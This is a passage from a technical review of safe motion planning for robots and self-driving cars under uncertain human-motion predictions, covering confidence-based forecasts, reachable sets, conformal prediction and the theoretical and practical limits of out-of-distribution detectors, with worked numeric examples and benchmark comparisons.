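Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a gradual method for a small quadcopter that shares a room with someone walking. It uses the same formula as the planning-based predictor, but for single actions and with value as the opposite of cost:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Steps that lead straight to the person's goal have a high value, and β sets how strongly the forecast favors high-value steps. When β is high, the forecast concentrates on the best action, and when β is zero, every action is equally likely. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person can look irrational when they are only walking around a spill that the robot doesn't know about.

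The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a probability for each of several values and updates them after every observed action:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(observed action | β)

For example, suppose that at each step a person can either continue, with a value of 0, or swerve, with a value of −3. The robot considers only β = 1 and β = 0.1, and initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to β = 1, the higher confidence. A swerve has a probability of 4.7% if β = 1 and 42.6% if β = 0.1, so each observed swerve multiplies the odds of β = 0.1 over β = 1 by about nine.

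| Observed so far | Belief that β = 1 | Predicted chance of a swerve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 9% |
| One swerve | 0.50 | 24% |
| Two swerves | 0.10 | 39% |

Confidence returns more slowly because a step in which the person continues is only 1.7 times as likely under β = 1. It takes nine such steps to bring the belief back to 0.9. The actual system uses about ten values of β. It also gives older observations less weight, because the same model can fit a person well at one moment and badly at the next.

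The planner rejects any point on its path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%. If the person could reach a certain point only by swerving, and one swerve in ten would take them there, the estimated risk at that point is 0.9% at first, 2.4% after one swerve and 3.9% after two. The robot would therefore plan through that point at first but go around it after the first swerve.

A wider forecast can also make a path look safer than it is. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere within 2 metres, the chance of finding them in any one square with 30 cm sides is only 0.7%. That is below the 1% limit, even though the person's position is almost unknown. The risk along the whole path would be higher, but the method uses only the highest risk at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on the robot to replan as the risk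 becomes clearer.

A test of the method used 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated quadcopter that either updated its confidence parameter β or kept it fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) or 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating version usually stayed further from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances from them, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

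Surprisingly, permanent low confidence was not the safest choice around the spill. The thinly spread probabilities may be one reason, though the experiment did not test this. The people were also recorded, so they could not react to the quadcopter, which flew at no more than 0.25 m/s. A car moves much further between plans, so it has less opportunity to correct an optimistic estimate.

### Can the same idea work with a neural network?

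Fisac and colleagues point out that a neural network can supply the values and the robot can update β while lightly retraining the network. The robot could also use a falling β to decide when retraining is worthwhile.

Most learned predictors output paths and probabilities directly, without assigning values to actions. A simple adaptation would use the logarithm of each path's probability as the path's value. The formula then raises every probability to the power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the waiting car, weights of 0.9 for "stays" and 0.1 for "turns" would become 0.55 and 0.45 at β = 0.1. This would reduce a forecast's overconfidence, but it can't restore a path that the network left out.

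In *Probabilistic Human Motion Prediction via A Bayesian Neural Network*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a network for robots that work near people. The network estimates its epistemic uncertainty, which the robot can use to judge whether it has encountered a similar movement before. The researchers report safer and more efficient interaction, but predicting body movements near a robot is a very different problem from predicting traffic.

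### Avoiding everywhere a person could go

The most cautious planner ignores how likely each movement is and avoids every position that a person could reach. A person's reachable set contains all the positions they could reach by a given time, within assumed limits on speed, acceleration or turning. For a pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the set is a circle with a radius of 2 metres after one second and 4 metres after two.

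These sets quickly fill a street. If two pedestrians stand on opposite kerbs of a road 7 metres wide, their circles meet in the middle after 1.75 seconds. A car 25 metres away at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) takes 1.8 seconds to reach them. By then no gap is guaranteed, so the planner has to slow the car down, although the two people will probably stay where they are.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise that excludes actions with too low a probability under the current model and treats all the others as equally possible. With a cut-off of 10%, the swerve in the earlier example would be excluded at first, when its probability is 9%, and included after one observed swerve raises it to 24%. The planner would then have to avoid everywhere the swerve could lead. Because the method doesn't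 use the exact probabilities of the remaining actions, it is less sensitive to a wrong starting belief.

The method also tracks how the robot's belief about a person's goal could change, so it can calculate how long the robot would need to recognise that the belief was wrong. The robot can plan cautious manoeuvres until then. Bansal and colleagues found their forecasts less conservative than full reachable sets, both in simulation and on a real robot.

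Even a full reachable set is safe only if other road users stay within the limits it assumes. In the 2022 Cruise crash, the other car was travelling at 40 mph in a 25 mph lane, so a set that assumed drivers keep to the speed limit would not have covered its motion. Assuming a higher speed would cover that car but make the sets larger for all other drivers.

A planner could also use reachable sets only after an alarm. Prashar's master's thesis at TU Delft, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), describes an earlier design that does this when an ensemble of simple networks detects a distribution shift. Prashar doubts that the ensemble could be extended to modern predictors without too much computation.

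### Drawing a safety region from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the size of the safety region from errors that the predictor has already made. It works with any predictor and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve:

1. Run the predictor on K recorded cases that it did not train on, and measure its errors.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ and take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
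4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new predicted position, and plan a path that stays outside it.

For example, nine past errors might be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 3.0 metres. With δ = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is the eighth-smallest error, 1.4 metres. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than 1.4 metres. A miss rate of 5% would require at least 19 past errors. With fewer, the position is greater than the number of errors, and the radius becomes infinite.

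The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide the same rare failures that an average displacement error can. Suppose one scene in 20 is a rare interaction, and the actual position is always outside the circle in those scenes. Coverage of about 84% in the other scenes is still enough to reach 80% overall.

A plan also needs regions for many future steps at once. Dividing a total miss rate of 20% among 20 steps is simple, but it leaves only 1% for each step, which requires large circles. Prashar instead scales the errors at each step by a typical maximum for that step, then applies the recipe to the largest scaled error on each path.

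### When the old errors no longer apply

The 80% guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the past errors and the new one are equally likely in any order. This fails if snow, a new city or different driving habits make the new errors systematically larger. The circles then stay the same size but contain the actual position less often.

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction resize the circles as results arrive. With a target miss rate of 20%, for instance, the software might size its circles for a rate 4 percentage points lower after each miss and 1 point higher after each success. A lower rate gives larger circles. The changes balance out when one forecast in five misses. But Prashar notes that such methods guarantee the target rate only in the long run. Misses can still cluster at the start of a dangerous interaction, before the circles have grown.

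Robust versions enlarge the circles in advance. They assume that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old errors, the same quantity that determines the delay of CUSUM, stays below some limit. The largest shift within that limit then determines which past error to use. With plenty of calibration data, 80% coverage requires these radii:

| Largest assumed divergence | Radius to use |
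| --- | --- |
| 0 | 80th percentile of past errors |
| 0.044 | 90th percentile |
| 0.14 | 95th percentile |
| 0.43 | 99th percentile |

A margin can help with shifts that are too small to detect quickly, because the larger circles are in place from the start. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 steps, CUSUM would need roughly 157 steps to detect a divergence of 0.044, or about 16 seconds at ten steps a second.

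It is hard to choose the limit on how much conditions can change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust regions to changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms, but a developer rarely knows how large these changes will be. The guarantee fails if the actual change exceeds the limit, but setting the limit too high may leave the car with nowhere to drive.

### What happened in the Delft simulator

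Prashar wanted to enlarge the regions only when needed. The planner compares its recent forecasts with what other vehicles actually did, and treats a vehicle as an outlier if the error exceeds the usual radius. For those vehicles, it estimates how much the ego vehicle's presence has increased the errors:

new error = old error / (1 − 0.2 × exp(−d² / 128))

d is the distance between the two vehicles in metres. The formula raises errors by 25% when the vehicles are touching, 14% at 8 metres and less than 1% at 20 metres. These percentages come from parameters that Prashar chose, not from measured reactions to a car. The planner uses the formula to calculate a divergence and then a robust radius.

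The tests started from 100 recorded nuScenes scenes in a simulator called BITS, where other vehicles follow a learned driving policy. To create a shift, Prashar changed their speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles near the ego vehicle every four seconds. The target coverage was 80%. The failure rate is the share of time steps in which the ego vehicle was in a collision or off the road.

| Safety region | Coverage | Average size | Smallest distance to others (average) | Failure rate |
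| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Always set for a large shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |
| Larger for outliers | 78% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 19.3% |
| Larger for outliers, more sensitive alarm | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |

Using the larger regions all the time gave the best coverage and the greatest distance from other vehicles, but also the worst failure rate. With vehicles on both sides, the large regions left no usable path, and the car often went off the road. This version also had the least smooth ride, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 1.45 m/s³, compared with 1.20 to 1.23 for the others. Enlarging the regions only for outliers worked better, although even the best version spent 16% of the time in a collision or off the road.

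The planner could also break its distance rule in exchange for a penalty, and the reported violation rates were between 20% and 28%. Inaccurate vehicle outlines in the simulator caused some of these violations. A region that contains the other vehicle 80% of the time offers little protection if the planner drives through it.

The more sensitive alarm flagged 21% of cases without a shift and 31% with one, so most of its alarms under the shift would have occurred anyway. In this design, a false alarm usually only makes the region slightly larger, which is much less disruptive than braking.

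### The car's own caution changes the traffic

Prashar imposed the speed changes, but a real car can cause a shift by driving more cautiously. Other people then respond to driving that differs from the driving in the calibration data. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated this with vehicles that cross a circle towards roughly opposite sides and plan around one another.

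They first collected errors from vehicles that used no safety regions, then calculated regions from those errors and drove with the regions in place. In another version, they repeated the process several times, retraining the predictor and recalculating the regions after each change in driving. Only the ego vehicle used the regions in the two-vehicle test, while all three vehicles used them in the three-vehicle test. The last column of the table shows how often the actual position was outside the region, with the allowed rate in brackets.

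| Vehicles | Regions | Collisions | Ego reaches goal safely | Travel time | Outside region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | None | 43% | 57% | 6.1 s | – |
| 2 | Calculated once | 0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s | 0.3% (15%) |
| 2 | Recalculated | 1.5% | 97% | 6.8 s | 4.1% (15%) |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s | – |
| 3 | Calculated once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s | 40.4% (10%) |
| 3 | Recalculated | 0% | 97% | 11.9 s | 7.1% (10%) |

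The regions calculated once were much too large with two vehicles, where some runs ended in a deadlock, and too small with three. This may be because caution changed how far the other vehicles deviated from their intended paths. When the ego vehicle left more room in the two-vehicle test, the other vehicle's average deviation fell from 0.12 to 0.08, so it was probably easier to predict. When all three vehicles became cautious, the others' average deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.72. A fixed extra margin would have helped with three vehicles but made the problem worse with two.

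Repeated recalibration settles only if people's reactions are weak enough. If an extra metre of margin changes the other vehicles' errors by half a metre, the next correction is half a metre, then a quarter, and so on. If the extra metre changes the errors by more than a metre, the corrections can keep growing. In the three-vehicle test, a version that recalculated the regions without retraining the predictor became unstable again after further rounds.

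Another problem is that the car has to drive with the wrong regions while it collects data for the right ones. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by starting with a very large region and shrinking it gradually. Each new radius has to cover the latest measured error q and whatever the change in driving could add:

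new radius = q + κ × |new radius − old radius|

κ is the most that people's deviations from the forecast can change when the radius changes by one metre. If the old radius is 2 metres, the measured error is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres instead of 0.8. If the measured error stays at 0.8 metres, the next radius is 0.85 metres.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, this method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. When the car recalibrated without the extra allowance, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and later recovered. With regions calculated only once, coverage stayed near zero. But the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car, which the predictor was designed to ignore, so at least some of the misses were probably harmless. In a second test with quadcopters, every method avoided collisions,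 because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid them and reacted little to the changes.

The guarantee holds only if the first radius is already safe and the value of κ is reliable. A developer could estimate κ from ordinary traffic, but people may react much more strongly in a rare interaction.

### Keeping two plans open

Larger regions don't distinguish between possible errors. If the planner can identify a specific alternative to the prediction, it can prepare for that future separately. It chooses a first move that suits every future it rates as plausible, then plans a different continuation for each.

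Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s, 25 metres from the point where the waiting car would cross its path. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 14 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for one more second, it has only 11 metres left and cannot stop in time. If it slows at 3 m/s² during that second, it is travelling at 11 m/s with 12.5 metres left, and it needs only 8.6 metres to stop. It can then still stop if the other driver turns, or speed up again if the other driver keeps waiting.

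Bouzidi and colleagues tested an example of this approach, a several-path planner that had fewer collisions than the one-path planner. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a method that plans over sampled futures. In an open-loop test, where the plans did not affect the traffic, 0.96% of its plans led to a collision, compared with 3.71% for DIPP and 6.87% for GameFormer, two earlier methods. The new method also forecast more accurately, with a minADE of 0.64 m compared with 0.81 m for DIPP, so planning for several futures may not be the only reason for its lower collision rate.

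This approach can prepare only for the futures the planner is given. If the predictor omits the turn, the planner must get it from another source, such as a reachable set or a planning-based predictor. Each extra branch also limits the first move, and enough unlikely branches would make the car as hesitant as planning for the full reachable set would.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is useful even when the reason the forecast is wrong is unknown. Reducing speed from 14 to 10 m/s cuts the braking distance from 14 metres to about 7. If the car slows down and speeds up again at 2 m/s², this adds only 0.6 seconds to the trip. A complete stop at the same rates delays the car by 7 seconds, plus the time spent standing still. Passengers would barely notice one false alarm every ten minutes if the car only slowed down, but would be annoyed if it stopped each time.

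A planner can become safer partly by driving less. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adjusts the plans of VAD and other learned planners before the car carries them out. On 220 simulated routes, it reduced VAD's collisions from 117 to 97 although the car drove further, and the rate fell from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Both rates are far too high for real roads. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the planner's reward for progress reduced collisions further, including per kilometre, but the car moved forward much less. Removing a geometric check for overlaps with other road users raised collisions from 10 to 17 with almost no change in distance, so the check made driving safer with little loss of progress. The study did not test whether to distrust a forecast, but tests of fallbacks also need to compare both collisions and distance driven.

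Existing tests measure unnecessary caution only indirectly. Binny and Dixit report travel time, which in the two-vehicle test rose by 25% when regions were calculated once and by 12% when they were recalculated. Prashar reports jerk. Neither study counts how often the car braked when the original forecast would have been good enough.

Stopping also isn't always safe. A car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks oncoming traffic, and one that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A planner that ignores people's willingness to make room can get stuck, because every path appears to lead to a collision. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

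Handing control to a person takes time and requires someone to be there. The Tempe test car had an operator, but she was looking at her phone, and the robotaxi in the Las Vegas crash was empty. If a driver needed five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over, a car at 14 m/s would travel 70 metres in that time. A person can be more useful once the car has stopped, for example by deciding how to get past an obstacle, but the software must still stop the car safely first.

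### The driver behind

Sudden braking also affects the people behind the car. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 14 m/s, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², it stops within 14 metres. The follower travels 21 metres before braking and another 14 metres while braking equally hard, so it needs 35 metres but has only 34. If the ego vehicle slows at 3 m/s² instead, it takes about 33 metres to stop, and the follower has plenty of room. Zoox issued a recall over a collision in which a motorcycle hit one of its vehicles after the vehicle braked needlessly hard.

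The follower might also swerve into the next lane. A learned predictor trained on few examples of cars braking hard for no visible reason may predict that the follower will stay in lane, so the swerve produces another large error. If the monitor then triggers more hard braking, further evasive moves become more likely. Binny and Dixit describe the same kind of feedback, but over several rounds of calibration instead of a few seconds.

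The simulations do not show how human drivers would react, because the simulated vehicles keep planning around the ego vehicle. A distracted driver might not react at all, and an impatient one might overtake a hesitant robotaxi. A planner can reduce the risk by checking the gap to the vehicle behind before choosing how hard to brake, and by slowing gently while the evidence against a forecast is still weak.

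## What can no detector see, and how far can published scores be trusted?

Slowing gently after a weak alarm limits the harm from false alarms, but it doesn't help with failures that trigger no alarm. Better detectors will catch some of these failures, but no detector can catch the ones that nothing in the car's recorded data distinguishes from ordinary traffic.

### Two drivers with the same history

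Suppose two drivers are waiting to turn left at the same junction. They arrived at the same speed, stopped in the same place and have stood still for two seconds. One then keeps waiting, while the other does something no driver in the training data did, such as reversing across the junction. Until then, the car has recorded the same history h for both, so any score s(h) is also the same. The detector therefore raises an alarm for both drivers or for neither, whatever its threshold.

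Suppose two drivers face the same familiar situation, and one responds normally while the other responds in an unprecedented way. A detector that uses only the prediction model's inputs gives both cases the same score, because the inputs are identical. If it raises an alarm in 10% of such pairs, it catches 10% of the unprecedented responses and raises a false alarm for 10% of the ordinary ones. Its detection rate always equals its false-positive rate, so its AUROC is 50%. This applies to ensembles, feature densities, learned classifiers and the gradient score.

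The limit is less extreme when only some failures are indistinguishable from harmless cases. Suppose 40% of failures follow histories distributed exactly like those of harmless cases, and a detector identifies the other 60% perfectly. At a false-positive rate of f, it catches at most 0.6 + 0.4f of the failures. Its AUROC can't exceed 80%, and catching 95% of failures would require a false-positive rate of at least 87.5%.

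De Vita and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.1% for simulated collisions at intersections. By the same reasoning, at most about 8% of those collisions can have been indistinguishable from safe driving. That is plausible, because they computed the score only one second before impact.

An alarm for both drivers can still be useful. If recorded drivers did many different things after this history, a learned error estimate can be high for both, and the planner can prepare for several outcomes. But the estimate can't warn of behaviour that never appears in the data, because there are no examples of the resulting errors to learn from.

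### What more sensing or waiting can change

More sensor data can help distinguish the two histories. The driver who is about to move may have turned the front wheels or looked towards a gap in traffic. Tracks don't include these cues, but a detector that uses camera images might pick them up if its network retains them.

A cue is more useful the more often it appears before failures than at other times. If 30% of drivers who are about to turn have already angled their wheels, and 5% of those who will keep waiting have done the same, an alarm based on the wheels catches 30% of the turns at a false-positive rate of 5%. Further processing of that cue can't widen the gap of 25 percentage points. Sensors also can't record a decision the driver hasn't made yet.

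Waiting also helps, because the driver's movement becomes part of the history, but the ego vehicle may not be able to wait long. At 14 m/s and 25 metres from the point where the paths cross, it must start braking within 0.8 seconds. If the movement takes half a second to stand out from measurement noise, only 0.3 seconds remain. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle could wait almost 1.8 seconds before braking. Slowing down early therefore gives a detector more time to collect evidence, even before anyone knows what the other driver will do.

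### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the limits of detection more generally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar data and must produce a rule that also recognises unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's rule approaches the performance of the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

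If a share α of the test cases is unfamiliar, the error to minimise is

risk = (1 − α) × (share of familiar cases flagged) + α × (share of unfamiliar cases missed)

For any fixed rule, the risk is a straight line in α, the share of cases that are unfamiliar. If familiar and unfamiliar cases have identical inputs, the best rule when α is below 0.5 is never to raise an alarm, which gives a risk of α. When α is above 0.5, the best rule is always to raise one, which gives a risk of 1 − α. The lowest possible risk therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0 as α increases from 0 to 1. The algorithm has no unfamiliar examples and can't estimate α, so it must choose one rule for every α. Because that rule's risk is a straight line, it can't equal the lowest possible risk at every α.

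Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable whenever the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, provided that the available rules can reach zero error on familiar data and, separately, zero error on unfamiliar data. In the example, "never raise an alarm" makes no errors on familiar data, and "always raise an alarm" makes none on unfamiliar data. The paper also requires the model to sort familiar inputs into classes, which the example leaves out. The two waiting drivers are an extreme case of overlap.

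Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions don't overlap. This result applies to sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions on which inputs the rules can accept or flag. VC dimension measures how many different patterns the rules can fit, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value normally makes learning possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

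They also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. For fully connected neural networks and distributions without overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital recordings technically meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because twenty positions on a one-centimetre grid 100 metres wide allow 10¹⁶⁰ different histories.

Another result covers cases with a finite number of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the lowest possible error both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. The paper concludes that researchers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

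### A gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is less pessimistic under additional assumptions. But they also disprove a conjecture in the 2022 paper, showing that without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable even if the algorithm can use any rule and the amount of data it needs can vary between distributions.

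Their positive results assume more than a lack of overlap. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance τ from familiar ones, for example, a detector can raise an alarm whenever no training example is within τ of the new input. This rule never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are needed to keep false alarms rare.

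That number can be enormous. If one measurement ranges from 0 to 10 and τ is 1, ten cells cover the range. A history of 20 positions has 40 measurements, so a grid with the same spacing would have 10⁴⁰ cells. Because vehicles move smoothly, real histories occupy only a tiny part of the grid. Even so, a rare familiar history may have no training example nearby.

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data can't change too abruptly. Detection is also learnable if the familiar data have a density and form a convex region, meaning that any weighted average of two familiar inputs is also familiar. Traffic doesn't fit the convexity assumption well, because the average of a path that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right goes through the obstacle.

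All these results concern changes in the inputs. A new type of roundabout might differ enough from the training data for them to apply. They don't apply to the two waiting drivers, because the inputs in that case don't differ from the training data at all.

An impossibility theorem shows that no algorithm succeeds for every distribution in a large class. That class may include many distributions that never occur on a road, so none of the theorems proves that detectors fail in real traffic. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but they leave this for others to investigate.

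### Why an unfamiliar scene can look likely

A detector can use a density model to estimate how common each input is, but in several experiments from 2018 and 2019, such models gave unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites these experiments, along with a 2020 paper by Kirichenko and colleagues on how the design of normalizing flows, one kind of density model, contributes to their limitations.

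An alarm that flags low-density histories can miss a very unusual one, even if its density model is perfect. Suppose a history consists of 40 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the sum of their squares. That sum is about 40 in a typical history and 0 in a history of all zeros, so the density of the all-zero history is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times higher. Histories close to all zeros almost never occur, but the alarm would not flag this one because it has the highest density of all. In traffic, the equivalent might be a track that is suspiciously regular because software filled in a hidden car's positions with average motion.

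An alarm for both unusually high and unusually low densities would catch this case, since the sum of squares is about 4.5 standard deviations below its average. But density also depends on how the developer describes the scene, so the same traffic can be ranked differently. If all speeds from 0 to 20 m/s are equally common, a model of speed gives them all the same density. A model of braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, gives 2 m/s ten times the density of 20 m/s.

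### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors that use the features or the uncertainty of a network trained only on familiar classes. In their view, a feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those in training, and an uncertainty score measures whether the network is unsure which familiar label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

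One test used an image network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to detect dogs as unfamiliar. A feature-distance score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, because training had never required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats.

Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that no real detector would have. It still couldn't clearly separate the most difficult images. They call the remaining error irreducible, which goes a little too far, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might do better with the same features.

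Using only the most useful feature directions raised the distance score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the unfamiliar data. With one network, the directions that helped most on one dataset made detection worse on two others. Li and colleagues report that larger networks, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar data don't remove the underlying mismatch either.

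Experiments on images support this argument, but it has not been proven, and the researchers acknowledge that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The argument fits some driving results. In the Shifts dataset, for example, uncertainty scores failed to pick out new cities.

For driving, one reply comes from Guérin and colleagues, who point out that a monitor needs to recognise wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs, but this doesn't cover every case. If a new scene produces the same internal features as a familiar one, the network makes the same forecast. If people then behave differently in the new scene, the forecast is wrong and the features contain no sign of the error. The argument about identical histories then applies to features too, and a better sensor won't help unless developers also retrain the network to use it.

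### How many alarms are real?

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms on the road, because real failures are rarer there. At its best threshold, the cost-quantile detector of Farid and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-negative rate of 7.9%, in a test where 3.5% of the cases were failures. If p is the share of failures, the share of alarms that are real is

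0.921p / (0.921p + 0.084(1 − p))

The table shows what happens in a million checks if the error rates stay the same while failures become rarer.

| Share of failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 32,235 | 81,060 | 28% |
| 1% | 9,210 | 83,160 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 921 | 83,916 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 92 | 83,992 | 0.11% |

If one case in 10,000 is a failure, only about one alarm in 900 is real. With one check per second, the car would raise about 300 false alarms an hour, while a failure would occur about every 2.8 hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real.

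The test is too small to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. It has about 2,480 harmless cases, so even a detector with no false alarms would have a 95% upper limit of about 0.12% on that rate. The false-negative rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 90 failures. If the failures were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 3% to 15%. The true uncertainty is larger because many cases come from the same scenarios.

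The table assumes that both error rates would be the same on the road, which nobody has shown. The false-positive rate could be much lower on a quiet motorway, or higher in a city where harmless surprises are common. Failures on the road might also be harder to recognise than those in the simulation. The figure of one in 10,000 is only an example, not a measurement. Still, the false-positive rate would have to fall very far before most alarms were real.

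### Can several alarms do better than one?

Suppose the detector waits for three high-cost outcomes in a row, in line with Farid and colleagues' suggestion. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.084³ = 0.06%, and the detector still catches 0.921³ = 78% of failures. With one failure in 10,000 cases, about one alarm in nine would then be real, instead of one in 900.

But false alarms close together often have the same cause. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur in 2.1% of harmless cases, and only about one alarm in 270 is real. In highway scenes, Guo and Su found that the probability of a switch between their low-error and high-error modes was between 0.15 and 0.32 per step, so a mode lasted about three to seven steps on average. Three alarms in a row could easily come from one high-error period.

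Requiring different detectors to agree has the same weakness. Farid and colleagues combined four detectors, including their own, and counted an alarm only when all four agreed. The individual false-positive rates were 3.4%, 3.5%, 3.7% and 11.8%. If the false alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 0.0005%. The measured rate was 1.5%, almost 3,000 times higher. The combination also missed 61.6% of the failures. With one failure in 10,000 cases, about one in 390 of its alarms would be real.

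These detectors all estimate danger from the same scene, so a close but harmless manoeuvre can set off all of them. A detector that uses different information, such as the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, might make errors that are less correlated with theirs.

### What counts as a success in each benchmark?

AUROC depends on what the researchers count as a positive case, and the main tests differ widely on this. It doesn't depend on how rare failures are.

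| Test | Positive case | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New cities and weather (Shifts) | The scene comes from a city or weather absent from training | The forecast may still be good |
| Removed manoeuvres (De Vita and colleagues) | The path belongs to a type removed from training | The label may depend on the future |
| Altered histories (Guo and Su) | The researchers moved past positions to increase the error | The change is artificial and large |
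| Hand labels (Farid and colleagues) | A person judged the error relevant to the plan | There are only about 90 cases |
| Simulated crashes (De Vita and colleagues) | The vehicle crashes one second later | Half of all test runs end in a crash |

The test with removed manoeuvres has a problem that can't be seen in the scores. De Vita and colleagues classify each path by adding up a measure of turning, which is positive for left turns, negative for right turns and zero for straight driving. As printed, one of their rules removes every path with a total below 1. That would remove straight driving as well as right turns, leaving a network trained almost entirely on left turns, and would help explain why training was unstable.

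The total appears to cover the whole recording, including the part the network has to predict. A car that drives straight during its observed history and then turns would therefore count as a positive case, although its history may be the same as that of a car that continues straight. No detector could distinguish the two cars if their histories were the same, so part of the gap between 70% and 100% may be impossible to close.

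Guo and Su say the altered histories in their test represent the effects of sensor failures, snow, emergency vehicles cutting in and unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour, but they don't compare them with recordings of such events.

Hand labels come closest to what a planner needs, but they depend on human judgement. If the people labelling the plots had wrongly marked 1% of the harmless cases as failures, about 25 of the 90 cases marked as failures would actually be harmless.

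### One method, two sets of scores

A detector's score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. For example, the feature mixture of Wiederer and colleagues had an AUROC of 56.8% on Shifts. In Guo and Su's comparison, a method with the same name and citation scored 74% on highways, 69% in mixed urban traffic and 62% in dense urban traffic.

The two papers apply the method to different data. The original paper uses the predictor's internal features, which are available before the outcome is known. Guo and Su ran every method in their comparison on the stream of prediction errors, which is available only afterwards. The positive cases also differ, and the altered histories raised prediction error far more than the new cities and weather in Shifts did.

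The size of the change alone could explain the gap. If the scores of familiar and changed cases follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 56.8% means their averages are 0.24 standard deviations apart, and 74% means they are 0.91 apart. The same detector would therefore go from the lower score to the higher one if the change were 3.8 times as large. For the same reasons, DC-MMD's AUROC of 93% on highways doesn't show that it is better than the gradient score, which reached 71% on Shifts. A fair ranking would need both methods to run on the same forecasts, with the same positive cases and time limit for raising an alarm.

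### Which predictors and road users do the tests cover?

The predictors in these tests are fairly old. GRIP++ dates from 2019, FQA and Trajectron++ from 2020, and HiVT, which De Vita and colleagues used for the removed manoeuvres, from 2022. Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model that Kim and colleagues study, has about 10 billion parameters and outputs the ego vehicle's own path, so these tests offer little guidance on how to monitor it. Even if a monitor can be used with a newer model, engineers would have to measure the monitor's error rates again, because a better predictor makes different mistakes.

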